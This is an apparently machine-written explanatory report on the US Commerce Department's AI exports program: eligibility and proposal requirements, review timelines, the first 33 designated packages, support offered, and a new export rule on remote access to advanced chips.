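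Suppose a Japanese company supplies the $60 million of servers in the example. It is the largest hardware provider, so the consortium needs the exception. It can get the exception only for a package meant for Japan, so the same team could not offer its package to Indonesia. If the Japanese company supplied $30 million of the servers and an American member supplied the other $30 million and the networking, the American member would be the largest provider and the consortium would not need the exception.

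Whether a company needs the exception is separate from the 51% test, which depends on where the hardware is made. A Japanese company that builds its servers in Ohio might easily pass the 51% test and still need the exception. An American company that builds its servers in Japan wouldn't need the exception but might fail the test.

The applicant must name the companies for which it wants this status and explain in its national interest statement why each should have it. An American company must still be the anchor member. The exception doesn't cover companies from countries of concern, because ITA allows no exceptions to the ban on them.

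### Target markets and the competition

Every proposal must name at least one country or regional bloc. ITA also accepts packages for the global market, but those applicants should still list specific places, because they have to identify the foreign competition in their target markets and explain why their offer would advance US interests there. For example, a consortium selling AI that reads X-rays to hospitals in Kenya would name the Chinese or European systems those hospitals might buy instead, but it would not need a Kenyan buyer yet.

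Applicants can easily forget to address the competition because ITA asks for it in the part of the call about markets but not in the checklist of required contents.

### What goes in the proposal

The checklist has eight items:

1. A consortium overview, with each member's role, layers and ownership, the anchor member's attestations, and any request for National Champion status.
2. A description of the full-stack package, including the value of the hardware, its percentage of US content, the privacy and security measures, and the cybersecurity standards that those measures meet.
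3. The target markets.
4. The business and operational model: who will build, own, operate, deliver and support the package.
5. The kinds of federal support that would be most useful, such as loans, political risk insurance or help with export controls.
6. A national interest statement, which explains how the package serves the aims of Trump's order.
7. Disclosure of hardware-layer products and services from companies that are based in countries of concern or majority-owned from them.
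8. Export-control and national security information, including the items, destinations and uses that may fall under US controls, and the consortium's compliance program.

For the last item, ITA accepts preliminary information that doesn't identify the end user, since applicants may not know who that will be. For example, a consortium that doesn't yet have a customer in the Gulf could state that its servers contain chips that need a license for export there.

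Anyone working from a summary may miss some of the items. When the Department of Commerce (2026) opened the call, its press release listed only the first six items and referred readers to the Program's website for the rest. The law firm DLA Piper's *Department of Commerce seeks AI technology packages for export promotion* (2026) added the disclosures about countries of concern, but not the export-control information.

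Applicants may also include letters of intent or other evidence of buyer interest, descriptions of local partners, and plans for training, energy, telecommunications or fiber. The letters are probably worth the most effort, since evidence of demand strengthens the case that the package serves the national interest. Energy plans matter more if the package includes a new data center in a country with an unreliable grid.

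### How proposals fail, and what applicants risk

In its published answers, the Department of Commerce gives examples of why it rejects proposals. One is that the consortium can't affirm that it meets the ownership rules. This is probably the easiest way to fail, because the anchor member has to vouch for companies it doesn't control, and their ownership can change after it has checked. Another is that people associated with a member are under criminal investigation or indictment over export controls. An anchor member should ask about this before it signs anyone up, although people under investigation don't always know it. The department can also reject a proposal for weak cybersecurity or a poor fit with the aims of the order.

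Rejected applicants may submit a revised proposal with a short explanation of the changes. Neither the call nor the published answers set a separate deadline for resubmission, so a consortium rejected after 30 June would need to ask whether it can still use the portal.

Proposals contain prices, ownership details and sometimes technical information that a competitor would like to see. Members of the public can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, and ITA promises to protect confidential material only as far as the law permits. Applicants must mark confidential material when they file, and officials may disregard confidentiality claims that lack proper support. Officials may also share nonpublic material with other agencies and Program contractors, subject to confidentiality protections.

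Members of a consortium are still subject to antitrust law. Two cloud companies can offer their services in one package, but Commerce's approval won't protect them if they use the consortium's meetings to agree on prices or divide up countries for their other business. Members that compete outside the consortium should get legal advice before they exchange price lists.

The government does not reimburse the cost of preparing or revising a proposal, even if Commerce rejects it or suspends the call.

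## How proposals were judged and what designation brings

The Secretary of Commerce decides whether designating a package would serve the US national interest, after consulting the Secretaries of State, War and Energy and the White House science office.

### The national interest determination

A proposal first has to meet the eligibility rules. After that, the International Trade Administration lists four things for officials to consider:

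1. compliance with the Program's requirements;
2. potential to advance the aims of Trump's order;
3. national security, including export controls, who will use the technology and for what, cybersecurity and "other risk-mitigation considerations";
4. the design of the package's cybersecurity, and whether it fits American standards or comparable ones suited to the target market.

Officials can weigh the four considerations differently from one proposal or market to the next, and they do not rank proposals under a fixed scoring formula, so applicants can't easily predict a decision. There is no cap on the number of packages, so a strong proposal from Microsoft does not take a place from a small company. Unsuccessful applicants receive a notice of non-selection and may resubmit, but ITA does not promise to give reasons, so they may have to guess what to change.

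Two of the four considerations cover cybersecurity, but none covers safety testing of the models. For example, a consortium that wants to sell hospitals an AI system that reads X-rays must explain how it will protect the scans from intruders, but does not have to report how often the system misses a tumor. Officials could perhaps ask about the error rate under "risk mitigation", although that phrase appears in the item on national security.

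### How long the decisions took

At the start of the call, ITA allows 14 business days to check that a proposal is complete, but later in the document it allows 14 days. In both versions, it then intends to decide within 60 calendar days.

| Proposal filed | Decision due, with a 14-day check | Decision due, with a 14-business-day check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | 14 June | 20 June |
| 30 June 2026 | 12 September | 19 September |

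Commerce announced the first designations on 16 November, 58 days after the latest of these dates. A consortium that applied on the first day might have waited almost five months longer than it expected. The International Trade Administration had said it would consider proposals on a rolling basis, but in its 6 July update, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026), it reported no decisions and wrote only that the Secretary "will issue" them.

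The actual delay may have been shorter. The 60 days start only when ITA accepts a proposal as complete, and it can ask for clarification before then. ITA also promised to notify successful applicants in writing, and some may have received that notice before Commerce published the list. The dates were also only targets.

The International Trade Administration (ITA) received 78 applications, which probably slowed the process. David Fogel, the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Global Markets, told a congressional hearing in July that this was "probably three times" the department's internal estimate, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). The National AI Center, which was supposed to receive the proposals, may also not have been ready. In October, ITA still described Commerce as "establishing" the center, under its new name, the National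 SI Center.

The announcement came about four and a half months after the June deadline, so a future applicant should allow more time than the published timetable suggests.

### The first 33 packages

IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) reports that the 33 packages have only 19 anchor members because several companies lead more than one consortium. The 19 include Microsoft, IBM, the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, and Snowflake, which sells software for storing and analyzing data. The largest cloud companies therefore share the leading role, which small developers had worried in 2025 they would keep to themselves.

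Salesforce's package is built around AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. They run on Agentforce, the company's platform for agents. Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’* that Kendall Collins, who runs the company's government cloud business, leads the bid. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

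Another company on the list, Armada (2026), calls itself a "Sovereign SI Infrastructure company". In this industry "sovereign" usually means that a country keeps its computers and data under its own control, which could appeal to a government that wants American technology without sending its citizens' records abroad. Armada announced that Commerce had named it a "priority team leader", presumably another term for an anchor member.

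Commerce described the 33 applications it chose as the first batch, 财联社 reported, so officials may still be reviewing some of the other 45 or waiting for more information. The 33 are 42% of the 78 applications, but the acceptance rate won't be clear until Commerce accounts for the rest.

Press reports about AI "national champions" make the list harder to interpret. EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen AI* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the administration would designate more than two dozen AI firms, which the Journal expected to include Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. EconoTimes connected the plan with the Program, and the timing fits, since its article came out the day Commerce announced the 33 packages. But three days later Stan wrote that Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly "set to be named" national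 champions, as if that were a separate honor still to come.

The Journal's count of two dozen firms is higher than the number of anchors, 19, but it could include ordinary members of consortia. Of the five companies, IANS names only Microsoft as an anchor, but its article is about companies with Indian American heads, so the other four could also be anchors.

None of the five could be a National Champion Enterprise in the Program's sense, because that status is only for foreign companies.

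### What designation offers

The International Trade Administration offers designated packages four kinds of help, each with limits:

| Help | What ITA does not guarantee |
|---|---|
| Priority engagement with foreign governments, including introductions and advocacy for specific deals | That officials will advocate in any particular way, or that the buyer will choose the package |
| Opportunities to appear at Program events | That any buyer will come of it |
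| Priority consideration on export controls, including faster review of license applications for a deal | That the license will be approved |
| Priority referrals to federal lenders, and coordination between agencies | That any agency will provide a loan, insurance or other support |

A package will get "one or more" of these when officials consider it in the US interest. Taken literally, this means a consortium on the list could get only a place at a trade event. Commerce can also support a rival consortium, or an American company outside the Program, for the same contract.

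In its call for proposals, the International Trade Administration promises consortia only referrals to lenders, although it wrote in its July statement that support may include "federal financing access". Each lender applies its own legal powers and lending standards, so a consortium still has to qualify like any other borrower.

The Foreign Commercial Service, which leads the Program's work overseas, has about 200 people and is present at roughly a third of US diplomatic posts, IANS reports. That is about six people for each of the 33 packages, and they also have to help other exporters. At the July hearing, lawmakers and officials discussed whether Commerce and the State Department had enough staff for this kind of work.

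Fogel replied that the offices cover about 95% of the world's economic output, which is reassuring for a company that sells to Japan or Germany. But the countries without an office must mostly be small economies, and commenters wanted the Program to compete with subsidized Chinese suppliers in some of them. A consortium with a package for a country without an office should ask which office would handle it.

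The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credits the government's general export advocacy with more than $383 billion in deals since January 2025, over five times the total for the same period under President Biden. The department published that figure in October, before it had announced any designations, so it is not a result of the Program. The total does suggest that companies value official advocacy, though some would probably have won their contracts without it.

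### Faster licenses and the new chip rule

Faster license review may be the most valuable benefit for a consortium that exports advanced chips. In the same week that Commerce announced the 33 packages, the Bureau of Industry and Security changed the value of this benefit by requiring exporters of these chips to get licenses in more cases. The requirement comes from *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November.

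Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. An exporter does not need the license if it meets the reporting requirements and the chips are for a company that is headquartered in the United States or has an ultimate parent headquartered there.

Suppose two consortia want to install the same servers in Malaysia. An American cloud company will own and run the first consortium's data center, so the exporter needs no license under this part of the rule and has no wait for priority review to shorten. A Malaysian telephone company will own the second consortium's data center, so the exporter needs a license. Designation is therefore worth more to the second consortium, because priority review could save it valuable time.

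The other group of cases depends on the data center's customers. Exporters need a license if they know that a data center, wherever it is, will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across linked data centers. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

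The Bureau reviews these applications case by case. Priority review could bring an answer sooner, but it would not make approval more likely.

The owner or operator of a data center also needs a license if the data center begins to serve such customers above the threshold after the chips arrive. A consortium that runs a data center will therefore have to keep checking who owns its customers. Data centers that provided this much computing power to such customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license to continue doing so.

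Until this rule, the Bureau had held since 2009 that export controls did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Companies wrote their proposals by 30 June, when that was still the Bureau's position, and some may now have to add customer checks to the business models they described. The rule could still change, since the Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

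By early December, neither Commerce nor the consortia appeared to have announced a sale, license or loan that came through the Program. Only three weeks had passed since the first designations, and large infrastructure deals usually take much longer.

Commerce did announce a large chip deal in those weeks, but made it directly with a foreign government. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), dated 23 November, describes an agreement to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers that US companies operate in Qatar. The deal includes security requirements for physical and remote access and for customer identity checks, and the Bureau will monitor compliance.

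The announcement does not mention the Program. Qatar got a commitment to authorize the chips, which is worth more than the priority consideration that designation brings. For the largest hardware sales, an agreement between governments may matter more than designation. Designated consortia might still sell software or services to those data centers.

### Would the deals happen anyway?

In June 2026, while companies were still preparing proposals, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should treat the Program as "economic statecraft", which usually means using trade and finance to achieve foreign policy goals. They warned against a Program that instead approves deals "industry would pursue anyway".

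If a company would have made the sale anyway, the government gains nothing from the time its officials spend on it. Omaar raised a similar concern in 2025, asking where federal help would make a difference.

ITA's rules partly address the criticism by favoring proposals in which US support could sway the buyer, but applicants do not have to show that it could. ITA also favors markets with proven demand, where a company is most likely to succeed without US support.

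The rule on anchor members adds to the problem because it means every consortium's leader has exported before. Salesforce does government work in more than 30 countries, so it clearly knows how to sell to foreign governments. It might still need help in the next country, but none of the four considerations requires it to explain why.

Commerce justifies the Program mostly as a way to compete with China and spread American technology. William Kimmitt, the Under Secretary for International Trade, said in March that America's leadership in AI "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies", the U.S. Department of Commerce reported. When the call opened, Kimmitt said the Program would support well-paid American jobs and help build the next generation of AI infrastructure on American technology and standards, according to the International Trade Administration. In April, Commerce Secretary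 Howard Lutnick spoke of getting American systems "deployed at scale around the world", CyberScoop reported.

These statements came before Winter-Levy and Tawil's article. Fogel testified a month after it and called the contest with China "a race America has to win", but IANS reports no reply to the criticism. The criticism could be right even if all the aims are good, because the Program serves them only if it increases exports.

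Fogel did say that small and medium-sized businesses were among the applicants, which helps Commerce's case. A small company that makes software for reading X-rays may have no way to reach a foreign health minister, whereas Microsoft can probably get a meeting without the Program. The Program is therefore most likely to produce sales that would not have happened otherwise when it helps small companies. How much they gain will depend on whether officials give their packages as much attention as those of large companies.

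### On-demand consortia

Since 30 November, companies have been able to apply as on-demand consortia for specific foreign deals. IANS reports that these applicants need to supply only the layers in the proposed deal. For example, if a hospital abroad already has servers and a good archive of scans and wants only a program to read them, a consortium could apply with just the model, the security and the screen that the doctors use.

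Commerce says companies can apply for specific export opportunities based on identified foreign demand, according to 财联社. This is stricter than the first call, which did not require a buyer. It is unclear what will count as proof of demand. A signed contract should be enough, but a team bidding in a public tender may have only the tender documents and correspondence with the buyer.

In the April call, the International Trade Administration (ITA) said it expected to cover on-demand consortia in later Federal Register notices, program guidance or both. Applicants should check those terms before relying on the April rules, which ITA wrote for pre-set consortia. Press reports on the new route give its opening date but no closing date. They also do not specify whether the 51% test and the conditions for anchor members apply, or how long a decision will take. The decision time could matter a great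 deal to a team bidding for a tender, because a buyer with a fixed deadline may not wait four and a half months.

The new route may be worth trying for the consortia behind the other 45 applications if they already have a customer. They could drop the weakest layers of their packages if the customer doesn't need them.
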